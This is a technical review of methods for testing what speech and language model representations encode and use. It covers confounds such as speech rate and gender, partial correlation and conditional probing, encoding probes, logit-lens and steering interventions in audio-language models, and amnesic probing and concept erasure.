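Suppose that a dimension correlates with speech rate at 0.7, and that rate correlates with phrasing accuracy at 0.8. If all three have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, we can write

dimension = 0.7 × rate + a

phrasing = 0.8 × rate + b

where a and b are unrelated to rate. If they are also unrelated to each other, the dimension carries no information about phrasing beyond what rate already reveals. It still correlates with phrasing at 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. A researcher who looked only at the dimension and the phrasing scores could easily conclude that the model encodes phrasing.

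The partial correlation exposes the problem. It subtracts from both variables whatever a straight line can predict from rate, then correlates the remainders. With D for the dimension, P for phrasing and R for rate, the formula is

partial correlation = (r_DP − r_DR × r_PR) / √[(1 − r_DR²)(1 − r_PR²)]

In the example, the partial correlation is (0.56 − 0.56) / √(0.51 × 0.36) = 0. If the dimension had correlated with phrasing at 0.65, the partial correlation would be 0.09 / 0.43, or 0.21, and the dimension would carry information about phrasing that rate does not.

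Training a probe on all the dimensions does not solve the problem. Suppose a linear probe can recover speech rate exactly from a pooled embedding that contains nothing else about phrasing. A probe trained to predict phrasing would then learn to output 0.8 × rate, and its predictions would correlate with phrasing at 0.8. It would score higher than the single dimension only because it recovers rate more accurately. Holding out speakers and tuning the penalty would not reveal the mistake, because fast readers in the test set also phrase well.

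A trained probe may rely partly on rate even when the representation encodes phrasing perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. In a simple example, each recording has a phrasing value and a rate value, in that order. The well-phrased recordings are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the poorly phrased ones are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The phrasing value alone classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. Giving rate the same weight as phrasing increases the margin to 1.41, so training produces a classifier that uses both. That classifier would misclassify a slow but well-phrased recording at (1, −2).

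Ridge regression similarly tends to spread weight across dimensions that vary together, because it penalises one large weight more than two moderate ones. If one dimension equals phrasing and another equals rate, the correct weights for predicting phrasing are 1 and 0. With the penalty set to a tenth of the number of recordings, ridge regression gives 0.81 and 0.14.

### Recordings that break the pattern

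One remedy is to test the probe on recordings in which rate and phrasing are unrelated. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, developed a way to select such test sets for brain imaging, where older people move differently in the scanner, so a supposed marker of brain ageing may only measure head movement. Their algorithm removes a few people at a time until the target and the confounding variable are nearly independent among those who remain. The remaining people become the test set, and the predictor trains on those who were removed. If the reading study used such a test set, a probe that had learned only speech rate would do no better than guessing the average.

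This works only if enough recordings break the pattern. If rate and phrasing are normally distributed and correlate at 0.8, only about 10 per cent of recordings combine above-median rate with below-median phrasing, and another 10 per cent do the opposite. Among 434 test recordings, that is about 44 of each. Adding 44 fast recordings with good phrasing and 44 slow ones with poor phrasing gives a balanced set of about 176, though rate and phrasing would still be somewhat related within each half. Chyzhyk and colleagues warn that when the two variables are very closely related, their algorithm may pick the same test set every time.

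A low score on the balanced set is also hard to interpret. The representation may lack information about phrasing, or the probe may have learned to use rate instead because that was easier in the training recordings. Balancing the training set as well would help distinguish these two explanations, but would leave fewer examples to train on.

Researchers can sometimes control for a confounding feature by choosing examples that all contain it. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues, 2026) did this for word onsets in Gemma-4-12B, a language model that takes in raw audio without a separate speech encoder. A linear probe distinguished frames with word onsets from other frames inside words with an F1 of 0.76. But a new word usually starts with a change from one phone to another, so the probe may have detected phone changes instead.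 A second probe, trained to tell word onsets from phone changes in the middle of words, reached 0.85, which detecting phone changes could not explain.

Matching controls only for the differences that researchers think of. Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that other cues could help a probe detect word onsets, including phone identity, stress, duration and short silences. For instance, no English word begins with the last sound of "sing", so a probe that recognises this sound can rule out a word onset.

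### Testing within one gender or one speaker

A probe for pitch cannot benefit from recognising gender if all the test speakers are women. But even a good probe's score will fall, because pitch varies less among women than among people in general. As with the children's reading speeds, the same error gives a lower score when the range is narrower. Suppose men's average pitch has a mean of 120 Hz and a standard deviation of 20 Hz, and women's has a mean of 210 Hz and a standard deviation of 25 Hz. The table compares two probes on equal numbers of men and women, then on women only.

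| Probe | R², men and women | R², women only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts only the average for the speaker's gender | 0.80 | 0 |
| Predicts pitch with a typical error of 15 Hz | 0.91 | 0.64 |

The probes score similarly on the mixed-gender group, although one has no information about individual voices. Their scores within one gender differ clearly.

Epidemiologists call this remedy restriction. *Confounding*, an introduction for medical researchers, notes that restriction makes it harder to get a large enough sample and limits how far the results generalise. A speech corpus with 20 speakers might have only ten women, and a probe that works for them may not work for men.

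Testing within one speaker controls for more, because everything permanent about the voice stays constant. Tanibata and colleagues achieved part of this effect without excluding any speakers by labelling pitch relative to each speaker's median. About half of every speaker's frames then count as high, so gender alone can't predict the label, though it still helps a probe that also has access to F0. Neither approach controls for features that change along with pitch during an utterance. Speakers often raise their pitch and loudness together, so a pitch probe might still rely on loudness.

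Comparing layers can also help show whether a probe for one feature needs information about another. In Gemma-4-12B, the R² for the logarithm of F0 fell from 0.93 in layer 4 to 0.24 in the last of the 48 layers, while the F1 for gender was 0.998 in both layer 8 and the last layer. This suggests that the gender probe does not need precise information about pitch. But Rahul and colleagues predicted F0 from single frames and gender from pooled vectors, and a speaker's average pitch may be much easier to recover from a pooled vector than a frame's pitch is from a single frame.

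### Controlling for a feature statistically

Partial correlation has the advantage of using every recording. It also works for trained probes, with the probe's predictions on test recordings replacing the single dimension. But it assumes linear relations. If very slow and very fast readers both phrase badly, subtracting a linear fit leaves the curved part of the relation, and a dimension that tracks rate may still appear to encode phrasing.

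Controlling for speech rate also assumes that the researcher has measured it without error, which is rarely true. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show the consequences using simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Both rise on hot days, and over 120 days they correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. When Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times with the noisy ratings, ice cream sales appeared to have a statistically significant link of their own with deaths in 92 per cent of cases.

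The same thing happens in the phrasing example if the measurements of speech rate have a reliability of 0.8. The measured rate then correlates with the dimension at 0.63 instead of 0.70, and with phrasing at 0.72 instead of 0.80. The partial correlation is 0.21, the same value we found for a dimension that does carry extra information about phrasing. With 434 independent recordings, this would be more than four standard errors above zero. Collecting more recordings would make the false result look more certain, because it would reduce the sampling error but not the bias.

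Controlling for a feature can also hide a real effect. Speech rate over a whole recording depends on the length of the pauses, and pauses are a large part of phrasing. Subtracting this rate may therefore remove some of the phrasing information the researcher is looking for. Measuring rate only while the child is speaking would reduce the overlap.

Another version of the method subtracts the effect of rate from every dimension before training the probe. Chyzhyk and colleagues advise estimating this effect on the training recordings alone, then applying the same correction to the test recordings, because estimating it on both together can bias the score. A flexible model could also remove nonlinear effects of rate, but it may overfit and remove unrelated information.

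### What a representation adds to a known feature

Instead of removing speech rate, a researcher can give it to the probe. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a known baseline and another on the baseline together with the representation. The difference between their scores measures what the representation adds. For continuous features, this is the gain in R²:

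gain = R²(rate and representation) − R²(rate)

In the example, speech rate alone explains 64 per cent of the variance in phrasing (R² = 0.64). Adding the dimension that correlates with phrasing at 0.56 does not increase R².

Conditional probing differs from training one probe on the representation and another on the baseline, then subtracting their scores. Suppose speech rate, the baseline, explains 64 per cent of the variance in phrasing, and a representation with no information about rate explains another 20 per cent. Subtraction gives 0.20 − 0.64, or −0.44, which wrongly suggests that the representation adds nothing. Conditional probing gives 0.84 − 0.64, or 0.20, because its probe receives rate as well as the representation.

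Hewitt and colleagues showed that conditional probing can change conclusions about layers. They predicted parts of speech from the language model RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with a vector for the word itself as the baseline. When they subtracted the baseline's score from RoBERTa's, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. With conditional probing, they found that only the part predictable from the word itself faded, while the information the model had added from context lasted much longer. For named entities and sentiment, both methods gave the same trend.

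A similar experiment on speech could test why F0 is harder to recover from the middle layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. Measuring how much a probe improves on a baseline of each speaker's average pitch would show whether these layers also lose pitch changes within an utterance or mainly lose the speaker's usual pitch.

Conditional probing has the same weakness as partial correlation when the baseline contains measurement error. With a reliability of 0.8, measured speech rate explains only 51 per cent of the variance in phrasing. A representation that tracked the true rate perfectly would explain 64 per cent, and the gain of 13 percentage points would look like information about phrasing beyond speech rate. Overfitting can cause the opposite error and hide a real gain.

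The size of the gain also depends on how much improvement is possible. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's score with a floor, the best score possible from simple inputs such as speech rate, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input. The difference between the floor and the ceiling is the headroom. Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies. When the data changed, the conditional gain for one quantity fell from 0.58 to 0.31, while the headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The models still recovered about 95 per cent of the headroom, so the smaller gain does not show that the representation deteriorated.

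Two corpora might have different headroom for phrasing because rate predicts phrasing better in one of them, or because one has noisier labels. Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly in the simulated data, but researchers have to estimate them for real recordings. If they underestimate the ceiling, the representation seems to recover a larger share of the headroom than it does.

### Predicting the representation from the features

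All these methods predict a feature from the representation. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) call the usual kind of probe a decoding probe. Their encoding probe instead predicts the representation from a set of known features, and they measure how much worse the prediction gets when they remove some of the features.

Their main speech model was the base version of wav2vec 2.0. They also used one version tuned to transcribe speech and another that they had tuned to identify speakers. For each frame, they assembled five sets of features:

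- 25 acoustic measurements, including pitch, formants and MFCCs.
- The probability of each phone at that moment, as estimated by a separate program.
- The identity of the speaker.
- A 100-number vector for the current word, which does not depend on the sentence.
- Syntax, such as the word's part of speech and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree.

They took up to 15 frames from each utterance in LibriSpeech's 100-hour training set, which gave about 230,000 frames after they removed silence. A ridge regression predicted each frame's vector from all the features. They used 80 per cent of the data for training and 20 per cent for testing, with the same speakers in both, and chose the penalty by cross-validation. The score was the unexplained variance:

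unexplained variance = 1 − R²

The contribution of a feature set is the increase in unexplained variance when the regression is fitted again without that set. If the unexplained variance were 0.50 with all the features and 0.58 without the phone probabilities, their contribution would be 0.08. Every set is measured on the same scale, as the share of the representation's variance that only it can explain.

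The method credits each set of features only with the variance that the other sets cannot explain. Suppose one dimension equals average pitch, and gender explains 80 per cent of the variance in pitch. Removing gender from the regression leaves the unexplained variance at zero, because pitch still explains the whole dimension. Removing pitch raises the unexplained variance to only 20 per cent, because gender still explains the rest. Removing both raises it to 100 per cent. Because two sets can have small separate contributions but a large shared one, Shen and colleagues also removed some sets in pairs.

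### Easy to decode but a small part of the whole

A linear probe can decode a feature perfectly even when that feature accounts for very little of a representation's variance. For example, if a vector has 100 independent dimensions with equal variance and one of them equals pitch, a linear probe would predict pitch with an R² of 1, though pitch accounts for only 1 per cent of the vector's variance.

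Shen and colleagues found a similar contrast in wav2vec 2.0. They first trained linear probes to decode speakers and phones. The table gives the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each speaker or phone.

| Layer | Speakers (%) | Phones (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 43.7 | 39.9 |
| 4 | 69.8 | 63.1 |
| 6 | 45.7 | 69.8 |
| 9 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| 12 | 94.5 | 46.3 |

The best layers score 94.5 per cent for speakers and 70.3 per cent for phones, but this does not show that speaker identity is the more important of the two, because the tasks are different and have different numbers of classes. The speaker scores may also partly reflect microphones and rooms, since volunteers record LibriSpeech's audiobooks with their own equipment.

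The encoding probe gave the opposite ranking. In every layer of the original model, removing the acoustic features or the phone probabilities increased the unexplained variance more than removing speaker identity did. The same was true of the model tuned for transcription, where speaker identity contributed even less. In that model's upper layers, phonetics contributed more and acoustics less than in the original model.

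Tuning for speaker identification had a much stronger effect. From about layer 7 onwards, removing acoustics or phonetics hardly made a difference, while removing speaker identity left almost all the variance unexplained. A decoding probe could still predict phones from the top layers well above chance, even though phones made up almost none of the variance there.

This result may apply only to familiar speakers. Shen and colleagues tuned the model on the same 100 hours of LibriSpeech that they used for the probes, so it had learned to identify these speakers. They also tested a public model tuned on VoxCeleb, a different collection of voices, and got results much like those of the original wav2vec 2.0. They suggest the unfamiliar data or a different tuning procedure may be responsible.

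They also used the method to separate words from syntax. In wav2vec 2.0 and BERT, removing the word vectors did more damage than removing syntax, but each set contributed something the other could not replace. Both contributed more in BERT than in the speech models. Syntax's separate contribution is evidence that probes for syntax do not succeed only by recognising words. However, a 100-number vector does not capture everything about a word, so some of the contribution attributed to syntax may come from word information the vector misses.

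### Limits of the encoding probe

The ranking of feature sets depends partly on their size. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the same as the acoustic set, the vectors' contribution fell to 57 per cent of its original value. With 10 numbers, it fell to 29 per cent. Shen and colleagues therefore trust comparisons of the same feature across models more than comparisons between features. But size cannot explain why speaker identity ranked below acoustics, because the speaker set was larger, with one column for each of roughly 250 speakers, compared with 25 columns in the acoustic set.

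The form of the features also matters, since phone probabilities explained more of the representation than a single phone label per frame. But shuffling a feature set instead of removing it, which keeps the number of inputs the same, gave nearly identical results, as did sampling different frames.

The researchers tried to predict the speaker from the acoustic features of a single frame, to see how far acoustics and speaker identity overlap. A linear classifier was right only 6.1 per cent of the time, and they concluded that these features contain almost no information about the speaker. I think this conclusion is too strong. Always guessing the most common speaker would be right about 0.4 per cent of the time, and knowing every speaker's gender would raise this only to about 0.8 per cent. An accuracy of 6.1 per cent is therefore compatible with considerable overlap between pitch and gender,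 and the encoding probe would not count that overlap towards either acoustics or speaker identity.

Because the encoding probe is a linear regression, it can miss nonlinear relations between the features and the representation. It is also observational, so a large contribution does not show that a feature causes anything in the model. Omitted features can add to the apparent contribution of any included feature that varies with them. Measurement error in an included feature has a similar effect, as it does in partial correlation.

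Shen and colleagues did not include speech rate or phrase boundaries, and they removed pitch only as part of a set of 25 acoustic measurements. We therefore cannot tell from their results how much of wav2vec 2.0's representations any one of these features accounts for. Researchers could use the same regression to find this out for pitch by removing pitch on its own, then together with speaker identity.

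## Does the model use what a probe can read?

Decoding and encoding probes both measure how a feature and a representation vary together. Even when a probe scores high at predicting pitch from a layer and the test is sound, the layer may not represent pitch. If the layer does represent pitch, the model may still not use it.

### From decodable to represented to used

A feature is decodable if a stated kind of probe can predict it. People who say a layer represents pitch usually mean that the model has also learned to encode pitch in a form that later layers could read. A high probe score does not establish this, because the information may have passed through from the input. This is a real possibility for F0, which Tanibata and colleagues could read from the lowest layers almost from the start of pretraining. The probe may also have relied on gender instead of pitch, or memorised the speakers.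 Researchers can use control tasks to detect such memorisation.

Even a feature that the model has learned to encode may have no effect on its output. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, one for pitch and one for the current phone, and the rest of the network computes

output = 0 × pitch + 1 × phone

A probe could predict pitch perfectly even if changing the encoded pitch from 100 to 300 Hz would not change the model's output. This can easily happen in a transformer because each layer adds to the vector it receives, so information can stay in the vector for many layers without affecting anything.

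Whether a model uses a feature also depends on the task. An emotion detector built on HuBERT might use pitch while a speech recogniser built on the same vectors does not. Researchers who claim that a model uses a feature therefore have to specify which output it affects. They can then test the claim with an intervention, changing the representation and measuring the effect on that output.

The synthesis experiments with WavLM are interventions, but they measure the output of a vocoder. Janse van Rensburg and colleagues changed vectors from the sixth layer of WavLM-Large and passed them to the vocoder, so the model's 18 later layers never received the changed vectors. The vocoder is trained to reproduce a recording from WavLM's vectors, so it had to learn to use whatever in them indicates pitch, whether or not WavLM's later layers use it. To test WavLM itself, researchers would have to pass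 the changed vectors to layer 7 and check whether the model became worse at predicting the labels of hidden frames.

### Intonation in audio-language models

*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) is the most detailed study of whether speech systems use the prosody they encode. It examines four audio-language models, which answer written questions about a recording. In these models, an encoder turns the recording into vectors, a projector converts the vectors into a suitable input for a language model, and the language model writes the answer. Three of the four use Whisper-type encoders, which are not self-supervised, so the results show how information can go unused in a speech system, but not what HuBERT or WavLM does with pitch.

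For intonation, they used 430 recordings in which 72 speakers read short sentences as questions or statements. They trained linear probes on the projector's output and tested them on speakers left out of the training data. Accuracy was 71 to 81 per cent, compared with 51 to 58 per cent when the audio components had random weights.

Intonation may not explain all of this accuracy. Two of the three sentence pairs have identical words, but the third contrasts "We live in Ealing" with "You live in Ealing?" A probe that could only distinguish "we" from "you" would classify that pair correctly, which is a third of the recordings, and get half of the rest right by guessing, for an accuracy of 67 per cent.

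Next, Peng and Nuchged applied a logit lens to the language model. A language model normally applies its output weights only after the last layer, to give every possible next word a score. A logit lens applies the same weights to an earlier layer. They used it on the vector at the position where the answer would begin and compared the scores of words such as "question" and "statement". They did the same for emotions in two collections of acted speech, CREMA-D and VESUS. They excluded one combination of model and task because the model had trained on those recordings. In eight of the remaining 11 combinations, a late layer distinguished the categories well.

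To find out how much of this information reached the answers, they tested each model in three conditions. It received only a transcript, only the recording, or a transcript with a written cue such as "(asking a question)". They then calculated

recovery = (recording − transcript) / (transcript with cue − transcript)

Each term is the share of questions that the model recognised or, for emotions, the average share across the four categories. On another emotion corpus, for example, Audio-Flamingo-3 scored 0.207 with the transcript, 0.680 with the recording and 0.991 with the cue. Its recovery was (0.680 − 0.207) / (0.991 − 0.207), or 60 per cent.

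In seven of the 11 combinations, the late layer distinguished the categories, but the answers were worse than those given with a written cue. The table gives the results for intonation.

| Model | Probe accuracy at the projector (%) | Usable information in a late layer (bits, out of 1) | Recovery (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 81 | 0.32 ± 0.24 | 36 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 79 | 0.41 ± 0.19 | 31 |
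| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 71 | 0.23 ± 0.28 | 30 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 76 | 1.00 | 0 |

Emotion results varied more. Audio-Flamingo-3 recovered 92 per cent on CREMA-D but only 43 per cent on VESUS. In Phi-4, the information was lost before it reached the language model. A probe identified the four emotions in CREMA-D with 84 per cent accuracy from the middle of the encoder but only 54 per cent from the projector, slightly worse than with random weights. Probing only the middle layers would have overstated what the system could do.

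### How much information is there to use?

Peng and Nuchged scored the logit lens by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen question gets a higher "question" score than a randomly chosen statement. Guessing gives 0.5. For intonation, the AUC was 0.81 to 0.83 in the first three models in the table, but the usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it and measured with linear predictors, was only 0.23 to 0.41 of the 1 bit needed for a full answer. The margin of error for Audio-Flamingo-3 includes zero.

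These numbers are less contradictory than they seem. If the scores of questions and statements follow two normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.83 corresponds to about 0.27 bits, and the best possible cut-off classifies 75 per cent of recordings correctly. An AUC only measures how well the scores rank the recordings, so many recordings can still be hard to classify when the ranking is fairly good. The difference between "we" and "you" alone could produce an AUC of 0.78 and 0.33 bits, so results for the two pairs with identical words would be more informative.

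Because the late layer carries so little information, a recovery of 30 to 36 per cent is also weaker evidence that the models neglect intonation. The signal in that layer leaves some doubt about the category, which a written cue removes. In the example with normal distributions, a model that used the whole signal and had no preference for either answer would recognise 75 per cent of the questions. Assuming it recognised all of them with the cue, its recovery would be 75 per cent if it recognised none from the transcript, but only 50 per cent if it already recognised half. These three models probably do underuse intonation, but by less than the gap between their recovery and 100 per cent.

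A linear classifier could perfectly separate DeSTA2.5-Audio's late-layer vectors, but the model answered "statement" for every recording. Intonation may have no influence on how the model chooses an answer, or the influence may be too small to overcome a strong bias toward "statement".

### Pushing the answer in one direction

Peng and Nuchged then changed the late-layer vector at the answer position. Their simplest intervention added a multiple of the difference between the average vectors of two categories:

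h′ = h + α(μ_question − μ_statement)

They measured the effect on the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "question" to the probability of "statement". With the emotions split into pairs, larger values of α moved the answer towards the chosen category in all 18 combinations of model and contrast. In 15 of them, a large enough α made the model recognise every recording in that category. For instance, Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 37 per cent of the angry recordings in CREMA-D without the change and all of them with α = 2.

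This does not mean that the intervention made the model better at recognising anger. Say a model's log-odds for the answer "question" are −1 on a question and −3 on a statement, so it answers "statement" to both. Adding 2 to each gives +1 and −1, and both answers are correct. Adding 4 gives +3 and +1, and the model answers "question" to both. It classifies the question correctly in either case. Peng and Nuchged report that strong interventions also changed the model's answer for some recordings of the other category, and they describe the effect as a push in one direction, not a selective recovery of correct answers.

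They also replaced the late-layer vector of one recording with the vector from a matching recording in the opposite category. All the shifts again went in the predicted direction. The same swap in the first layer had almost no effect in the two models where they tried it, so the shifts don't result from just any disturbance to the network.

In DeSTA2.5-Audio, replacing a statement's vector with a question's raised the log-odds of "question" by 7.15, multiplying the odds by more than 1,000. Natural questions and statements therefore probably get very different scores from this model. If so, the model responds to intonation, but a strong bias toward "statement" hides the response. I think this fits the evidence better than the idea that the model doesn't use intonation.

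The interventions show that the later layers respond to these vectors, but not how much those layers rely on the same information without intervention, as Peng and Nuchged acknowledge. A less interesting explanation for an effect so late in the network is that the difference between the average vectors may partly point in the direction that the output weights use to score the word "question". Adding more of that direction raises the score almost by definition.

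A companion study of emotion, *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026), deals with both problems. Across five models and two corpora, the models' answers were correct 47.4 per cent of the time on average, while a linear probe at the same position reached 75.2 per cent. Peng and Nuchged then estimated how strongly each model favoured each answer and adjusted the scores to compensate. Accuracy rose by 1 to 14 percentage points in all ten combinations of model and corpus, so part of the gap was due to these fixed preferences.

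They then separated the directions that the output weights use to score the four answers from the directions outside this set. Three outside directions were enough to identify the emotion in new speakers with 48 to 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. To test whether the models used such directions, they took pairs of recordings with the same speaker and words but different emotions and swapped four directions at a time. Swapping the directions that the output weights use changed the answer 2 to 36 percentage points more often than swapping random directions. For the outside directions, this difference was never more than 2.1 points.

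This is good evidence that a probe can decode emotion from directions that hardly influence the answer. But a direction's influence depends on the layer. When Peng and Nuchged repeated the swap at several layers in one model, the outside directions had the most influence in layer 20, where they pushed answers towards the other recording's emotion as strongly as the directions that the output weights use. A test at a single layer can therefore miss information that the model uses at an earlier or later one.

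### Depending on prosody without benefiting from it

A system can also depend on information that gives it no advantage. In *Does a prosody-trained representation help beyond trainable fusion?*, Moon and Brenner (2026) built speech recognisers on a frozen HuBERT. They added trainable modules that adjusted HuBERT's vectors using a second input, a 64-number representation trained to predict F0, energy and other prosodic measurements. For comparison, they trained an otherwise identical recogniser whose second input was always zero.

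The two recognisers' word error rates differed by less than 0.1 percentage points on three corpora of conversations and meetings. Even with zeros as input, the modules reduced the error rate by 0.7 to 1.5 points compared with a recogniser without them.

Nonetheless, the recogniser trained with prosody relied on it. When Moon and Brenner gave it the prosody of a different recording, its error rate rose by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Replacing the prosody with zeros raised the error rate by 4.9 to 16.9 points, although the other recogniser did well with zeros because it had trained with them.

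A large drop in performance after an erasure does not by itself show that the task requires the erased information, because some of the damage comes from giving the network an input unlike anything in its training. Moon and Brenner suggest that their extra prosodic input did not help because HuBERT's vectors may already contain much of the same information. They did not remove anything from HuBERT, so their experiment does not test whether the recogniser uses the prosody in those vectors.

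### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a test that removes a feature from a model's own representation. They first train a linear classifier to predict the feature. If w is its direction, scaled to a length of 1, they remove that direction from every vector:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

In iterative nullspace projection, researchers train a classifier on the model's vectors, remove the direction it uses, and repeat with a new classifier on the remaining vectors until a classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. They then pass the vectors on to the rest of the network and measure how well it performs its usual task.

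Removing directions lowers performance regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also remove the same number of random directions for comparison. As a second check, they give the network the true labels of the erased feature and retrain its final step. If performance recovers, losing the feature is enough to explain the drop.

Removing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT lowered its accuracy at predicting words from 94 to 62 per cent. Removing random directions instead lowered it to 90 per cent. Adding the true part-of-speech labels back after the removal raised accuracy to 97 per cent. BERT's final step clearly uses this information.

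By contrast, removing information about phrase boundaries did not reduce BERT's accuracy at all. These boundaries are the beginnings and ends of grammatical phrases in a text, not the prosodic boundaries of speech. Linear probes identified them with accuracies of 85 and 83 per cent, compared with about 59 per cent for always guessing the most common label.

In that experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, which made the task easy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's pretraining, removing phrase beginnings lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2. The corresponding random removals gave 57.5 and 57.3. Whether BERT uses phrase boundaries therefore depends on the task.

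### Refitting the probe after an erasure

Many studies remove only the single direction the probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this usually fails to erase the feature. Jiang tested language models pretrained on text, and also small sequence models on artificial tasks, such as tracking whether a binary string has so far contained an odd or even number of ones. None of these models process speech, but the argument applies to any linear probe.

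Let a feature y be either −1 or 1, and let the representation contain it twice:

h = (y, y)

A probe with the weights (1, 0) predicts y perfectly. Removing its direction gives

h′ = (0, y)

The old probe now always outputs zero, but a new probe with the weights (0, 1) is as accurate as the old one was. The model's performance collapses if it reads the first copy of y, even though y is still available, and doesn't change if it reads the second, even though it relies on y completely. We can't tell from either result whether the model needs y.

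Jiang checks the erasure by training a new probe afterwards. With the small models, removing one direction left a new probe's accuracy within 0.02 of its original value in 58 of 60 cases. On a task that required counting open brackets, the removal reduced one model's accuracy by almost a third, although a new probe could still read the bracket count perfectly.

Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, and measured the damage relative to guessing:

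relative drop = (original accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

If accuracy on the odd-or-even task falls from 100 to 60 per cent, where guessing gives 50, the relative drop is 40 / 50, or 80 per cent. On this task and a second one, repeatedly removing directions produced relative drops of 78 to 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of task and model, which suggests that the models need the information. Removing equally many random directions produced drops of at most 4 per cent. Earlier, removing a single direction had produced drops of at most 4.9 per cent, which made the information seem unnecessary.

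Removing random directions can also cause large losses. On the bracket task, Jiang's targeted removal of 100 of the 128 dimensions did not completely erase the information, while removing 100 random directions caused losses of 31 to 64 per cent. The comparison is clear only when fewer directions are removed. With 32 removed, one transformer lost 83 per cent after targeted removal and 4 per cent after random removal.

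After Jiang removed 23 directions from a small model, a new probe did no better than guessing, but the model still solved the task. This is a rare clear example of a model not needing information in linear form, though the information may have remained in a nonlinear form, which this kind of erasure does not remove.

The layer where a probe is most accurate also may not be the layer where the model is most sensitive to removing the probe's direction. In a language model that Jiang fine-tuned on the bracket task, the probe was most accurate in layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage in layer 7. Similarly, the layers where pitch or stress is easiest to decode in HuBERT may not be the ones where it matters most.

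### More precise erasure

Repeated removal finds copies of a feature one at a time and may destroy a lot of unrelated information. In the example with two copies, we could erase both in one step by removing the direction between the average vectors for the two values of y. The average is (1, 1) when y is 1 and (−1, −1) when y is −1, so the difference between them points along (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves (0, 0) for every input.

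*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats part of the BERT experiment with this approach, called mean projection, which removes one direction per category. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1 per cent before any removal.

| Feature removed | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removing the feature (%) | Accuracy after random removal (%) |
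| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | Repeated removal | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Grammatical relation | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Detailed part of speech | Repeated removal | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Detailed part of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Broad part of speech | Repeated removal | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Broad part of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

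BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so 765 or 779 removals leave almost nothing. For two of the three features, repeated removal did less damage than random removal, so it provided no evidence that BERT uses them. Removing a feature with mean projection always did more damage than random removal. LEACE, a related method that provably removes all linear information about a feature, gave similar results.

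The same idea works for a continuous feature such as pitch. Let c be the list of covariances between each dimension and pitch. Removing the direction of c from every vector changes the covariances to

c − c(c · c) / (c · c) = 0

Any weighted sum of the remaining values also has zero covariance with pitch, so on these recordings a linear probe can do no better than always predicting the average pitch.

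The covariance direction often differs from the probe's. In the earlier example, one dimension is pitch plus an unrelated signal, and a second is only that signal. If pitch and the signal each have a variance of 1, removing the probe's direction, (1, −1), leaves the sum of the two dimensions, from which a new probe can still predict pitch with an R² of 0.20. Removing the covariance direction, (1, 0), leaves only the unrelated signal.

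No method of this kind can separate features that always vary together. In a corpus of men and women, the covariance direction for pitch would contain much information about gender. If removing that direction made a model perform worse, the cause might be the loss of gender information rather than pitch information. Testing within one gender or one speaker would help to tell these apart, as it does with probes.

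### Causal tests on speech models

Little work seems to have tested whether self-supervised speech models use the information they encode about pitch or prosody. The closest experiments erased other features. Lin and colleagues erased groups of neurons associated with gender in a model fine-tuned to identify speakers. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* erased speaker directions and measured the effect with classifiers trained on the vectors, so its results show what remained decodable but not whether the models needed speaker information for their own training task.

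*Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024) examines how a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned to transcribe speech recovers the word "clean" when a speaker says "cleam pan", as English speakers often do before a "p". Probes indicated that the final layers shift from the spoken sound to the intended one. Interventions inside the model suggested that it needs very little of the surrounding speech to do this. The study concerns consonants, but it shows that such interventions are feasible in speech models.

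For prosody, the most direct evidence comes from changing the recording instead of the representation. *The Role of Prosodic and Lexical Cues in Turn-Taking* (2026) examines a system that uses self-supervised speech representations to predict who will speak next in a conversation. Flattening both pitch and intensity reduced the system's balanced accuracy on one task from 85 to 68 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the system lost about half of its advantage over chance. Flattening intensity had a larger effect than flattening pitch.

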